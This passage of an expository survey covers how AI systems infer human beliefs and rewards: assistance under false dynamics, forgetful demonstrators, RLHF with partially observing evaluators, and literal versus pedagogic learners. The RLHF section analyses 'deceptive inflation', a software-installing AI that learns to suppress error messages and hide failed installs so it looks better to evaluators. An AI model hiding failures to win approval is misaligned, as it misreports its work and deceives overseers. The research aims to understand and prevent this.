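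In another simulation, Reddy and colleagues drew on a finding from psychology that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how objects will move. The simulated user steered a point towards a target with four arrow keys, and thought that the keys set the point's velocity and that the point would stop when the keys were released. The keys actually set its acceleration, so the user kept overshooting the target or leaving the area. From these failures, the algorithm correctly inferred that the user expected to control velocity directly, without inertia. With assistance, the point tended to move straight to the target.

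### The Lunar Lander study

Simulated users have the kind of false belief that the method is designed to detect. To find out whether real people do too, Reddy and colleagues recruited 12 participants, with an average age of 24, to play Lunar Lander. The player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags without crashing or flying out of bounds. The flags could be in any of nine places, and each place was a separate training task.

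After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each participant played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. The order of the two conditions varied so that practice would not favour either one. Participants who began with assistance had no unassisted data yet, so the system estimated each participant's beliefs from the unassisted play of everyone before them. The researchers later checked that each participant's own data led to the same estimate.

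The game's physics depends on seven settings, including engine power and game speed. Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of these settings and had the algorithm estimate which of them best explained how people played. Game speed mattered far more than the other six. The inferred physics was slower than the real physics, with smaller forces and gentler motion. This fits the researchers' observation that players seemed to underestimate gravity and often hit the ground.

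Participants succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with assistance. The appendix plots the rates and reports F(1,11) = 109.58 for successes and 126.33 for crashes, both with p < 0.0001. The F statistic compares the average effect of assistance with how much that effect varied between participants, so values above 100 mean that nearly everyone benefited. With assistance, the spacecraft moved 30% more slowly on average, and participants switched between actions faster, at 84 actions per minute compared with 18 without it.

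Participants also rated their agreement with ten statements on a scale from 1 to 7, including these:

| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

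The assisted system could replace what players pressed, yet they felt that it did what they meant. The difference in the second row was not statistically significant. Assisted players reported that they still crashed fairly often (last row).

The study is good evidence that the assistance works, but weaker evidence that false beliefs caused the crashes. Someone who understands the physics but reacts slowly would also play as if the game were slower than it is, and an assistant that slows the spacecraft down would help that person too. One NeurIPS reviewer asked whether users in the grid experiments might know the real dynamics and fail only because of time pressure. Players rated their own grasp of the physics fairly favourably, but this doesn't settle the matter, because people with false beliefs are often confident.

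The study also did not infer anyone's reward. A second reviewer had suggested adding a different objective in Lunar Lander, such as hovering, to see whether the estimated beliefs would help IRL with real people. Without such a test, the evidence that estimated beliefs improve reward inference comes entirely from simulation.

Another difficulty in applying the method outside a game is getting a person to optimise a given reward, and the first reviewer asked how this could be done. The Lunar Lander reward included penalties for speed and tilt as well as the bonus for landing. If players cared only about landing, the algorithm would have wrongly modelled some of their indifference to speed as a belief about physics.

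Reddy and colleagues assume that the person's beliefs stay fixed, which they consider reasonable for someone who has practised with a system and still finds it unintuitive. The assumption is less reasonable for the user with the cart, who would soon notice the cart going the wrong way. The method also needs the real dynamics. Its models of internal dynamics were small, and the researchers report at most seven parameters in continuous tasks. Larger models would need better ways of choosing between beliefs that explain the actions equally well.

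The reviewers also asked how much a slight mistake matters. Hong and colleagues later simulated people with an illusion of control, who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. They found that the error in the inferred reward was small when this false belief had little effect on behaviour.

### Beliefs that change as memory fades

People also have false beliefs about the current state of the world, often because they have forgotten something. Someone looking for a mislaid phone may search several unlikely places, and an observer who assumes perfect memory will struggle to explain why. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person who forgets at a fixed rate, θ, and whose beliefs therefore change from moment to moment.

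The person's situation is a POMDP, so they see only part of the state. An ideal reasoner would update their beliefs with Bayes' rule after each observation. Zhu and colleagues' person also uses Bayes' rule, but applies it to a memory that may have changed since the last step:

1. A new observation enters memory.
2. A random process with parameter θ corrupts some of what is there, old observations included.
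3. The person works out a belief about the world from the whole corrupted memory.
4. The person chooses an action by the Boltzmann rule, with Q-values based on that belief.

The person's behaviour can therefore be sensible given what they remember and still look foolish to someone who remembers more.

The test environment was a T-shaped maze. The simulated person starts in a corridor, can look into a room at the bottom to see an object, and must then go to whichever end of the T contains the same object. At every step, the person forgets each sighting with probability θ. At θ = 0.4, the person still remembers a single sighting after three steps only 22% of the time.

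The simulated people had learned the best strategy for their own memory. With perfect memory, they glanced at the object and went straight to the goal. At θ = 0.4 they stayed to collect several sightings, and at θ = 0.7 they went back to check. With no memory, they skipped the room and guessed.

An observer can use this model to estimate θ from the demonstrator's actions. The algorithm keeps a set of candidate values for θ and, for each one, a set of possible memories. After every action, it increases the weight of the candidates that made the action likely. Over runs with eleven different true values of θ, the average error after 100 steps was 0.0087 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps. Different rates can produce similar behaviour for a while. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the algorithm could not at first distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, but it later settled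 on 0.4.

Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the person of what they had seen, or, for a larger penalty, tell them what to do. It rarely intervened when θ was 0.3 or less. It gave more reminders to moderately forgetful people, and mostly gave instructions when θ was 0.9 or more, because people that forgetful would forget a reminder at once.

This work drops the 2018 method's assumption that beliefs are fixed, but it still relies on the observer already knowing what the person wants. The observer also knows how the maze works and what kind of forgetting to look for, and all the people were simulated. Nobody has yet shown that the model can recover an unknown reward from a forgetful person.

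### Evaluators who see only part of what an AI did

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the person judges what an AI has done instead of demonstrating a task. Here too, the person may have false beliefs, in this case about what they are judging. Lang and Forré describe an early case from 2017, in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators sometimes gave good ratings when the hand was in front of the ball and only looked as if it were grasping it.

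Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns from such evaluators. Let s be everything that happened in one run of the AI, O(s) what the evaluator saw of it, and G(s) its return, or total reward. After seeing o, the evaluator has a belief B(s|o) about what happened, and judges the run by its expected return under that belief:

G_B(o) = Σ_s B(s|o) G(s)

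When comparing two runs, the evaluator follows the Boltzmann model with G_B in place of G. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it treats each judgement as being about what actually happened. It therefore learns the return G_obs(s) = G_B(O(s)), which is how good the run looks to the evaluator, and the AI learns to produce runs that look good.

Lang and colleagues define two faults that can result, both relative to an optimal policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if, compared with the optimal policy, the evaluator overestimates it more on average and it looks better. It shows *overjustification* if the evaluator underestimates it less but it is actually worse, as when a student spends a whole meeting proving that they worked hard and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

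They prove that, when what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened and not on chance, a policy that looks best but is not truly best must show at least one of these two faults relative to a truly best policy that does not look best. How good a policy looks equals its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so a policy that looks better but is worse must have a larger average overestimate or a smaller average underestimate.

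Their main example is an AI that installs software. It first installs a driver, earning 1 point. It can then stop or try to install a second package, which earns another 10 points if it succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. The AI can also suppress error messages, so that a failed attempt leaves the same log as no attempt, but hiding a failure loses a further r points. An evaluator who sees no mention of the second package believes with probability p_H that the AI hid a failure, and otherwise that it never tried.

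A visible failure brings the total to −4. A hidden failure looks like 1 − p_H(5 + r), so hiding errors looks better whenever p_H is below 5 / (5 + r). With r = 1, the evaluator would have to be more than 83% sure of a cover-up to remove the incentive for one. These are the values of the three policies in two cases, both with r = 1:

| Policy | True value, 50% chance of success | Apparent value, p_H = 0.5 | True value, 10% chance of success | Apparent value, p_H = 0.9 |
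|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try, showing errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, hiding errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the AI should try the installation openly, but RLHF teaches it to hide errors. A more suspicious evaluator fixes this. At p_H = 0.9, trying openly looks best, at 3.5 points against 3.3 for hiding errors. In the second case, success is so unlikely that the AI should stop. The evaluator is suspicious enough to make hiding errors unattractive, but this suspicion also makes stopping look terrible, so the AI attempts a hopeless installation to show that it has nothing to hide. More suspicion only replaces one fault with the other here, because a less suspicious evaluator, with p_H = 0.5, would have taught the AI to hide its errors.

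Lang and colleagues prove that even if the human model includes the evaluator's exact belief B, unlimited comparisons determine the return function only up to a constant and a set they call the ambiguity. This set contains every possible change to the returns that would leave all the evaluator's expectations the same. Such changes exist in the installation example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI was suppressing errors, so the feedback fixes only an average of the returns in the two cases. A return function can therefore give a huge reward for succeeding with errors suppressed and still fit the feedback perfectly, and an AI that maximises that function will hide its failures.

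Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators in four settings: the two above and two in which the AI could prove its success with a long log that the evaluator disliked reading. Standard RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four. A learner given the evaluator's belief chose the right one in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck because the ambiguity remained. It failed in the first setting of the table, where the AI still hid its errors.

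When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the belief matrix B cause limited error in the inferred return. Lang and colleagues prove that if the assumed matrix differs from the true one by at most a sufficiently small ρ, the error in the inferred return is at most ρ times the size of the true return times a factor that depends on B. This factor can be large when the evaluator's beliefs barely distinguish between different returns. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) proves a related bound on reward error, in which one term shrinks as the number of comparisons grows and another is proportional to the error in the beliefs about the hidden state.

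Writing down B is unrealistic for anything complicated, because B assigns a probability to every possible history and no evaluator thinks that way. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw. Each run has a list of true feature strengths λ, which the evaluator believes to be ε. The evaluator gives each feature an unknown value R, so the true return is the sum of λ × R over the features and the evaluator's rating is the sum of ε × R. The robot has to infer R from λ, ε and the ratings.

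They give the example of an evaluator who rates four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Suppose the evaluator gives that piece 2 points for being valid code, and the other ratings confirm that validity is worth 2. A robot that assumes the evaluator saw the flaw will infer that flaws are worth 0, and therefore harmless. A robot that accounts for the evaluator missing it will do better, because it will infer nothing about flaws from the ratings, but a large positive value for flaws would still fit them.

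One more piece of code can solve the problem. If the evaluator notices the flaw in an otherwise similar piece and rates it −3, the robot can work out that flaws are worth −5, even though the evaluator is still wrong about the other piece. In general, Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine the return function if the true feature list of every possible run is a weighted sum of feature lists that the evaluator believed in at some point. The evaluator doesn't have to be right about each run, but their beliefs must vary enough, and the robot must know what they believed.

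That last requirement is the hardest to meet, but Lang and Forré prove that a weaker one is enough. The robot may use a different model of the evaluator as long as that model covers the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of returns and ratings that the true model can. If the covering model also leaves no ambiguity, the robot infers the correct return function. A model covers the true one if a single linear translation turns its features into the evaluator's, both for what happened and for what the evaluator believed.

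They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, because researchers have had some success in translating these linearly into concepts that people understand. The proposal is untested. A richer model is more likely to cover the evaluator's real beliefs, but it always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model, so it may need more varied feedback to reach a single answer.

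## Literal or pedagogic: the theorem on which mistake costs more (2019)

A robot that expects to be taught reads too much into the behaviour of someone who is just doing a task, while a literal robot, which expects no teaching, misses part of what a teacher is trying to convey. The robot often can't tell which kind of person it is working with, so Milli and Dragan asked in 2019 which assumption is safer. They proved a ranking that holds in every task where the human and the robot share a payoff, and took it as a reason to prefer the literal robot.

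### Four players and a ranking

The setting is a game in which both players receive the same payoff. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is one such game. U(H,R) is the average payoff when the human follows policy H and the robot follows policy R. It can measure the reward that the robot goes on to earn, or just the accuracy of its estimate of the reward function. Each player after the first responds to the one before:

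- **H0, the literal human**, is the starting point. The proof allows any policy here, though H0 is usually Boltzmann-rational.
- **R0, the literal robot**, makes a best response to H0, meaning that no other robot policy has a higher payoff with H0.
- **H1, the pedagogic human**, makes an improving response to R0, meaning that H1 does at least as well with R0 as H0 does.
- **R1, the pedagogic robot**, makes a best response to H1.

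The theorem requires much less of the human than of the robot. The human only has to make an improving response, and can be irrational in any way as long as the pair does no worse than if the human had not tried to teach. A best response would mean always giving the single most convincing demonstration, which Milli and Dragan consider unrealistic.

The ranking is

U(H1,R1) ≥ U(H1,R0) ≥ U(H0,R0) ≥ U(H0,R1)

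and each inequality takes one line to prove:

- U(H1,R1) ≥ U(H1,R0), because R1 is the best response to H1.
- U(H1,R0) ≥ U(H0,R0), because H1 is an improving response to R0.
- U(H0,R0) ≥ U(H0,R1), because R0 is the best response to H0.

The robot has the wrong model of the human in two of these pairs. Of those two, the literal robot with a teacher ranks at least as high as the pedagogic robot with a literal human. Milli and Dragan conclude that "misspecification is worse in one direction than the other".

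The proof also applies at higher levels. If a human H2 adapts their teaching to R1, and a robot R2 makes a best response to H2, the same argument ranks the four human-robot pairs formed from H1, R1, H2 and R2. But it covers only adjacent levels, because H2 has adapted to R1 and R0 may misinterpret H2's demonstrations.

The cooking simulations of Malik and colleagues, from the year before, provide a rough check on the theorem. With noisy humans, the four success rates are in the theorem's order. With perfectly rational humans, the first two pairs tie and the last two are in reverse order, four percentage points apart. The reversal could be due to chance, or could arise because the success rates measure correct dishes rather than the reward the robots were maximising.

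### Grass and pavement

Milli and Dragan illustrate the two mistakes with a person walking to a goal. The robot knows that walking on the pavement is fine and has to learn from one demonstration whether walking on the grass is too. If grass is allowed, the two routes are equally good.

Suppose the robot initially gives a 50% chance that walking on the grass is allowed. If it is not allowed, everyone uses the pavement. If it is, a literal human has no preference and uses the pavement half the time, while a pedagogic human uses it only 10% of the time, because walking on the grass shows the robot that it is allowed. The showing model of Ho and colleagues predicts this 10% at α = 2.

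Both robots are certain that grass is allowed once they see someone walk on it. If the person takes the pavement instead, the literal robot gives a probability of 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or 33%, to grass being allowed. The pedagogic robot gives it only 0.1 / (1 + 0.1), or 9%, because it reasons that a teacher would probably have used the grass if it were allowed.

Let the payoff be the natural logarithm of the probability that the robot gives to the truth. A perfect score is 0, and confident mistakes are expensive. For the literal human with the pedagogic robot, there are three cases:

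- Half the time, grass is forbidden and the person takes the pavement. The robot gives the truth 91%, for a score of −0.10.
- A quarter of the time, grass is allowed but the person happens to take the pavement. The robot gives the truth 9%, for a score of −2.40.
- A quarter of the time, grass is allowed and the person uses it, for a score of 0.

The average is −0.65, and nearly all of it comes from the second case. The same calculation for every pair gives the theorem's order:

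| Human | Robot | Belief that grass is allowed, after seeing pavement | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 9% | −0.17 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 33% | −0.26 |
| Literal | Literal | 33% | −0.48 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 9% | −0.65 |

### The worst case and the average

The scores of the two mismatched pairs in the table are 0.39 apart, but the pairs differ in both the human and the robot. Replacing the teacher with a literal human, while keeping the literal robot, lowers the score by 0.22. Then replacing the literal robot with the pedagogic one lowers it by another 0.17. More than half of the gap therefore comes from teachers being easier to learn from, and would exist whatever the robot assumed.

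In Milli and Dragan's own version of the example, the whole gap can come from the human. Their teacher always walks on the grass when it is allowed. If each robot guesses the more likely answer, both behave identically, guessing "forbidden" after seeing the human walk on the pavement and "allowed" after seeing the human walk on the grass. Both are right every time with the teacher and 75% of the time with the literal human. The literal robot therefore scores 100% when paired with the teacher, while the pedagogic robot scores 75% when paired with the literal human.

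A designer can choose the robot but usually not the human, so the useful comparisons keep the human the same. In the ranking, the robot that assumes the correct kind of human does at least as well as the other robot, whether the human is a teacher or literal.

The ranking implies that the literal robot has the better worst case. Its lower score is U(H0,R0), because teaching can only help it. The pedagogic robot's lower score is U(H0,R1), the lowest of all four. In the example, the literal robot never averages below −0.48, while the pedagogic robot can fall to −0.65. This is a good argument for the literal robot if a designer knows nothing about the users and wants to limit the damage, and it doesn't involve comparing different humans.

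The theorem doesn't establish which robot is better on average. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot gains 0.09 with each teacher and loses 0.17 with each literal human, so it is better on average if more than about 65% of people teach. Milli and Dragan don't calculate this threshold, and it depends on the task.

The threshold is much lower in the block-building game of Lazarski and Fisac, where shape A needs two blocks at the side and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human's block and the robot's block each earn the pair 1 point if right for the shape and cost them 1 if wrong. Suppose that one person in four wants A. Suppose also that a literal human who wants B is equally likely to start at the side or on top, while a teacher who wants B always starts on top. These are the average scores:

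| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 1.5 | 2 |
| Literal human | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The scores are consistent with the theorem, and the literal robot still has the better worst case. But it now loses more when its assumption is wrong. Compared with what the right assumption would have earned with the same person, wrongly assuming that a teacher is literal loses 0.5 points, while wrongly assuming that a literal human is teaching loses 0.25. The pedagogic robot is therefore better on average when more than a third of people teach. So the theorem does not establish that wrongly assuming the human is teaching loses more by this measure.

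The literal robot always builds B, whatever the human does, so its 1.5 is an average of 2 for people who want B and 0 for people who want A. With the pedagogic robot, people who want A score 2, and literal humans who want B average 1. The theorem averages the payoff over everything the human might want, so its worst case is taken over kinds of human, not over goals. If the designer also cares about the worst-served goal, the pedagogic robot is the safer choice in this game.

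Lazarski and Fisac argue, partly in reply to the 2019 paper, that a pedagogic robot is easier to steer. In this game, the scores support their argument when A is unlikely enough that the literal robot ignores the evidence for it. In the grass example, the literal robot does respond to the person, so the argument is weaker.

### When the robot's response is not the best one

The proof assumes that R0 and R1 are exact best responses, so each robot must have a perfect model of the human it is built for. A robot built for a human who teaches, but with a slightly wrong model of how people teach, is not R1, so the inequality U(H1,R1) ≥ U(H1,R0) no longer guarantees that it does at least as well as R0 with H1.

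In the pedagogic robot's model of the grass example, teachers take the pavement 10% of the time when grass is allowed. If real teachers do so more than about 24% of the time, the literal robot does better even with teachers. Likewise, if people who are not teaching prefer the grass and take the pavement less than 24% of the time, the pedagogic robot does better with them. Milli and Dragan recognised that real people might break the assumptions, and then tested the four pairs on human demonstrations.

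A simulation from 2022 shows how far the order can move when the learners are not best responses. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained simulated robot arms to arrange three blocks in any of 35 ways. A "naive" teacher had learned only to reach the goals, while a pedagogical one also earned a reward during training when its own movements made the goal clear. The learners inferred the goal of each demonstration by asking which goal would have made their own policy act that way. With 100 demonstrations per goal, they identified the goal this often:

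| | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical teacher | 50% | 69% |
| Naive teacher | 31% | 61% |

The pragmatic learner did better with both teachers, and the mismatched pairs ranked in the reverse of the theorem's order. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because both learners relied on policies they were still learning, so neither was a best response to either teacher. The pragmatic learner had no model of a teacher. It earned an extra reward for recognising its own goals from its own movements, and this practice helped it with both teachers. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the two learners scored almost the same with the naive teacher, at 75% and 76%, and the mismatched pairs were back in the theorem's order.

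*A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) treats teaching and learning as the efficient transfer of beliefs, and concludes that communication can tolerate some violations of common ground, the assumptions both partners are supposed to share. This is compatible with the figures above, where a pedagogic robot that expects 10% when the truth is 15% still does better with teachers than the literal robot.

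### When teaching makes things worse

The inequality U(H1,R0) ≥ U(H0,R0) requires that, with a literal robot, a person who tries to teach does at least as well as one who does not. Milli and Dragan's example of a pedagogic human chooses each demonstration with probability proportional to the literal robot's resulting belief in the true reward, and can fail this requirement.

Suppose that someone wants one of two cups. They can reach for the left cup, reach for the right cup, or stop halfway between them. A literal human reaches for the cup they want 99% of the time and stops halfway 1% of the time. The literal robot can identify the cup from a reach but has to guess after a stop, so it is correct 99.5% of the time. The probability it assigns to the cup the person wants is 100% after a reach for that cup, 50% after a stop and 0% after a reach for the other cup. A teacher who follows the formula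 chooses each action in proportion to this probability. They reach for the cup they want two-thirds of the time and stop halfway one-third of the time, and the robot's accuracy falls to 83%.

The formula fails here because it leaves out how rarely a literal human would stop halfway. A robot that expects this teacher ends up with the same beliefs as the literal robot, so it is right 99.5% of the time with the literal human. The ranking of the mismatched pairs is reversed, and the literal robot is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well with teachers as with literal humans. A teacher who concentrated more strongly on the clearest demonstrations would avoid the problem.

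Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018) found in *When teaching breaks down* that real teachers can also misjudge their learners. The researchers told 20 adults that a machine switches on when blocks B and E are both on top of it, and asked them to choose examples that would teach this rule to someone who knew nothing about the machine. The teachers gave 8.2 examples on average, although three would have been enough to complete the task, and rated their confidence at 6.05 out of 7. The researchers then gave each set of examples to ten learners. Only half of the 200 learners made at most one mistake when predicting what the machine would do for all 31 combinations of blocks.

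The teachers had chosen good examples for the learners they imagined, who would consider only simple rules about blocks. When Aboody and colleagues gave the examples to a computer model with 30 such rules to choose from, it found the right rule for 15 of the 20 teachers. With 120 more complicated rules, it succeeded for only five. Some of the human learners had considered less obvious possibilities, such as the distance between the blocks or whether their letters spelled a word.

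This shows that a teacher's effort and confidence don't reliably indicate whether the assumption holds. It doesn't show that teaching backfires, because no learners saw examples from people who were not trying to teach. A robot may fit a person's idea of a learner less well than another adult does, since it may consider rewards that no person would think of.

### When the payoffs differ

Teaching takes effort, and a person may care about that effort more than the robot's designer does. If H1 improves the human's own payoff and not the shared one, the theorem can no longer compare results across the two humans. Each robot is still the best one for the human it expects, but nothing follows about how the mismatched pairs compare or which pair is worst.

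Language gives a clear example, because people like to be brief. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, simulated speakers who had to pick out one of five pictures by naming its colour, its shape or both. The speaker wanted to be understood but paid a cost for each word. The simpler speaker expected a literal listener. The more advanced one expected a pragmatic listener, who considers what else the simpler speaker could have said, and so left more for the listener to work out. Listeners chose the right picture this often:

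| | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler speaker | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| More advanced speaker | 80.5% | 81.2% |

The more advanced speaker had adapted to the pragmatic listener, so under the theorem's assumption the two together should have been at least as accurate as the pragmatic listener with the simpler speaker. They were 4.4 percentage points less accurate. The advanced speaker used fewer words per message (1.09 compared with 1.24), but the listeners had learned word meanings imperfectly and needed the extra words more than the speaker assumed.

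The shared payoff could include a penalty for using more words, and the theorem would apply again if the speaker's response then improved that payoff. But it would rank the pairs by a mix of accuracy and brevity, so a higher rank would no longer mean that the listener had understood better.

### Allowing for both kinds of human

A robot can also plan for a mixture of literal and pedagogic people. If half of all people teach, someone in the grass example takes the pavement 30% of the time when grass is allowed. A robot that responds optimally to this mixture gives a 23% probability to grass being allowed after it sees someone take the pavement. It averages −0.35 over the population, compared with −0.37 for the literal robot and −0.41 for the pedagogic one. As long as the robot has the proportions and both human models right, it can't do worse on average than either of the others, though here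 it barely beats the literal robot.

With more than one observation, the robot could also learn what kind of person it is dealing with. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to a related uncertainty. In it, a speaker advises a listener who is about to choose between mushrooms. The speaker may be thinking only of that choice or also of many later ones. A speaker with a short horizon tends to say which mushroom to pick, while one with a long horizon says which features are good or bad. A listener who assumes the wrong horizon can draw the wrong conclusion about the rewards. Sumers and colleagues report that inferring the horizon and the rewards together can reduce this risk.

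Recognising a literal partner helps little unless the robot changes its behaviour. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three language models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models built block structures from instructions, some of which left out a colour or a number. One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, left out details only when the model could infer them from the previous step. With the other, Literal Lisa, that inference was wrong for eight of the 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt, the model saw the structure the speaker had wanted.

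A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a clarifying question deducted 5. Guessing earns 10 points with Pia but loses 3.3 on average with Lisa, while asking earns a net 5 with either, so the better policy is to guess with Pia and ask with Lisa. When Bila and colleagues asked for confidence ratings in a separate experiment, all three models gave lower ratings to Lisa's incomplete instructions than to Pia's. But when the models could ask questions, they didn't use this distinction efficiently. Their errors included asking too often regardless of the speaker and guessing when they should have asked.

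## Literal or pedagogic: the test on human demonstrations (2019)

The ranking theorem assumes that each robot has a perfect model of the kind of human it is designed for, but nobody has such a model of real teachers. Milli and Dragan therefore tested both robots on demonstrations from real people. The literal robot inferred the reward at least as well as the pedagogic one, even from people who were asked to teach.

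### The demonstrations

The demonstrations came from Ho and colleagues' 2016 tile game, in which each of three colours is either safe or dangerous, so there are eight possible rewards. They had recruited 60 people through Mechanical Turk. Half only played the game, and half were also teaching a learner, whose points would count towards the teacher's bonus.

No learner responded during the game, and Ho and colleagues paid the bonuses as if every learner had done as well as possible, so the teaching group never found out how well they had taught. They had to imagine a learner, and their instructions would have led them to imagine a person, but Milli and Dragan gave the demonstrations to robots.

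### Two humans and two robots, step by step

The literal human follows the Boltzmann model, which gives the probability H_L(a|s,r) of each action a in state s under reward r. Milli and Dragan write the model with a temperature, the inverse of the rationality coefficient β, so a person with a higher temperature chooses actions more randomly. The literal robot starts by assigning probability 1/8 to each reward and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every move.

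The pedagogic human is the teacher from the 2018 paper by Ho and colleagues. On each move, this human earns a bonus equal to κ times the increase in the literal robot's belief in the true reward. The pedagogic human also follows the Boltzmann model, but with the bonus included in the reward, which gives the action probabilities H_P(a|s,r). The pedagogic robot updates its belief as the literal robot does, but uses H_P instead of H_L.

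The weight κ converts a rise in the literal robot's belief in the true reward into bonus points. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the bonuses over a whole demonstration add up to κ times the total rise in that belief. The belief starts at 1/8, so teaching can earn at most 7κ/8 points. Stepping on a dangerous tile loses 2 points, so its information alone justifies the step only if it raises the belief by more than 2/κ. Walking back over a safe tile loses no points, though it delays reaching the goal, and it earns a bonus for as long as the literal robot remains unsure. The model can therefore produce the loops that real teachers made.

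The literal robot becomes sure more quickly when it expects people to be less noisy. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, a person who is just doing the task has a temperature of 0.08. At that temperature, the person is e^25 times as likely to choose an action as one worth 2 points less, so a single step onto a tile is almost conclusive evidence that the tile is safe. But their simulated teacher imagines a learner that expects a temperature of 3, at which the ratio is only 1.9. This teacher believes that one step proves little, and so has a reason to repeat the step.

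Ho and colleagues chose these values because they produced paths that looked like those of real players. Milli and Dragan took their parameters from that paper. This should have helped the pedagogic robot, since its model of a teacher had been tuned to resemble the same people whose demonstrations it had to interpret.

### The literal robot does at least as well

After each demonstration, the robot guessed the reward it gave the highest probability. Milli and Dragan measured accuracy as the share of demonstrations for which this guess was correct. A guess had to be right about all three colours to count, so random guessing would score 12.5%.

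The four pairs ranked as follows, from most to least accurate:

| Rank | Order in the theorem | Order with real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teacher, pedagogic robot | Teacher, literal robot |
| 2 | Teacher, literal robot | Teacher, pedagogic robot |
| 3 | Literal human, literal robot | Literal human, literal robot |
| 4 | Literal human, pedagogic robot | Literal human, pedagogic robot |

The literal robot was significantly more accurate with people who were teaching than the pedagogic robot was with people who were not, which is the order the theorem predicts for the two mismatched pairs. As with the theorem, part of this gap may exist only because teachers are easier to learn from.

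The top of the table compares the two robots with teachers. Surprisingly, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal robot, even though it was built for teachers. Milli and Dragan point out that this ranking "carries a stronger implication" than the theorem, because a designer who trusted it would choose the literal robot for both kinds of people.

However, the difference between the two robots with teachers was not statistically significant. About 30 teachers gave eight demonstrations each. Even if every demonstration counts as independent, the margin of error on each accuracy figure is up to six percentage points, so a small advantage for either robot could easily go undetected. The data are good evidence that this pedagogic robot had no large advantage with real teachers, but weak evidence that it was worse.

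The order also shows which of the theorem's assumptions failed. Both robots did better with teachers than with literal humans, so people who tried to teach the literal robot succeeded, as the theorem assumes. The theorem also assumes that the pedagogic robot is the best possible response to the teachers, and with these teachers it was not. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one, as expected. The failure therefore came from the difference between real teachers and the model.

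### People who teach only some of the time

Milli and Dragan's first explanation was that some people in the teaching group were not really teaching, or not all the time. The theorem suggests why this would hurt the pedagogic robot more. Of the four pairings of human and robot, the most accurate and the least accurate both involve the pedagogic robot, so its accuracy will vary more if people vary between literal and pedagogic.

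To test this idea, Milli and Dragan first checked which model described each person better. The literal model fit better for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, while the pedagogic model fit better for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. Each group had about 30 people, so roughly three in the first group and nine in the second did not fit the expected model, and the difference depends on about six people.

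They then simulated a teaching group in which only 70% of people followed the pedagogic model and the rest were literal. The pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. If the pedagogic robot is right nearly every time with pedagogic people, an average of 90% means it is right about two-thirds of the time with literal ones.

A person might also switch between the two kinds of behaviour within one demonstration. Milli and Dragan modelled this by mixing the two policies at every step:

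H_M(a|s,r) = α H_P(a|s,r) + (1 − α) H_L(a|s,r)

At α = 1 the person always follows the pedagogic model, and at α = 0 always the literal one. A value of 0.5 best fitted the teaching group as a whole, but this is doubtful evidence that people teach about half the time, because mixtures with α = 0.01 or α = 0.99 also fitted far better than either pure model.

The likely reason is that each pure model assigns almost no probability to some ordinary human moves. Suppose a teacher makes a move that has a probability of one in a billion under the literal model and one in five under the pedagogic model. Adding just 1% of the pedagogic model to the literal model raises that move's probability to about one in 500. A few such moves can dominate the measure of fit, which multiplies the probabilities of all the moves. The large improvement at α = 0.99 suggests that real teachers also made moves that the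 pedagogic model had almost ruled out. The mixture's success may therefore reflect the faults of the two pure models more than how much people teach.

The fitted values of α also varied widely from person to person and tended to form two clusters. When every simulated teacher had α = 0.5, meaning they taught half the time, the pedagogic robot was right 97% of the time. When each simulated teacher had the value fitted to one real person, its accuracy fell to 90%. The robot does well over a wide range of α but loses accuracy on people who hardly teach at all, and an average α doesn't show that there are such people.

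### What the mixtures leave unexplained

Both simulations support the idea that some people taught less than the model assumes, but neither accounts for the result with real people. At 90%, the pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal robot in simulation, but not with real teachers. Milli and Dragan conclude that people must also depart from the model in other ways, and that the literal robot is less sensitive to those departures. They consider this a better reason to choose the literal robot than its insensitivity to α, since a designer can't list unknown departures in advance and correct for them.

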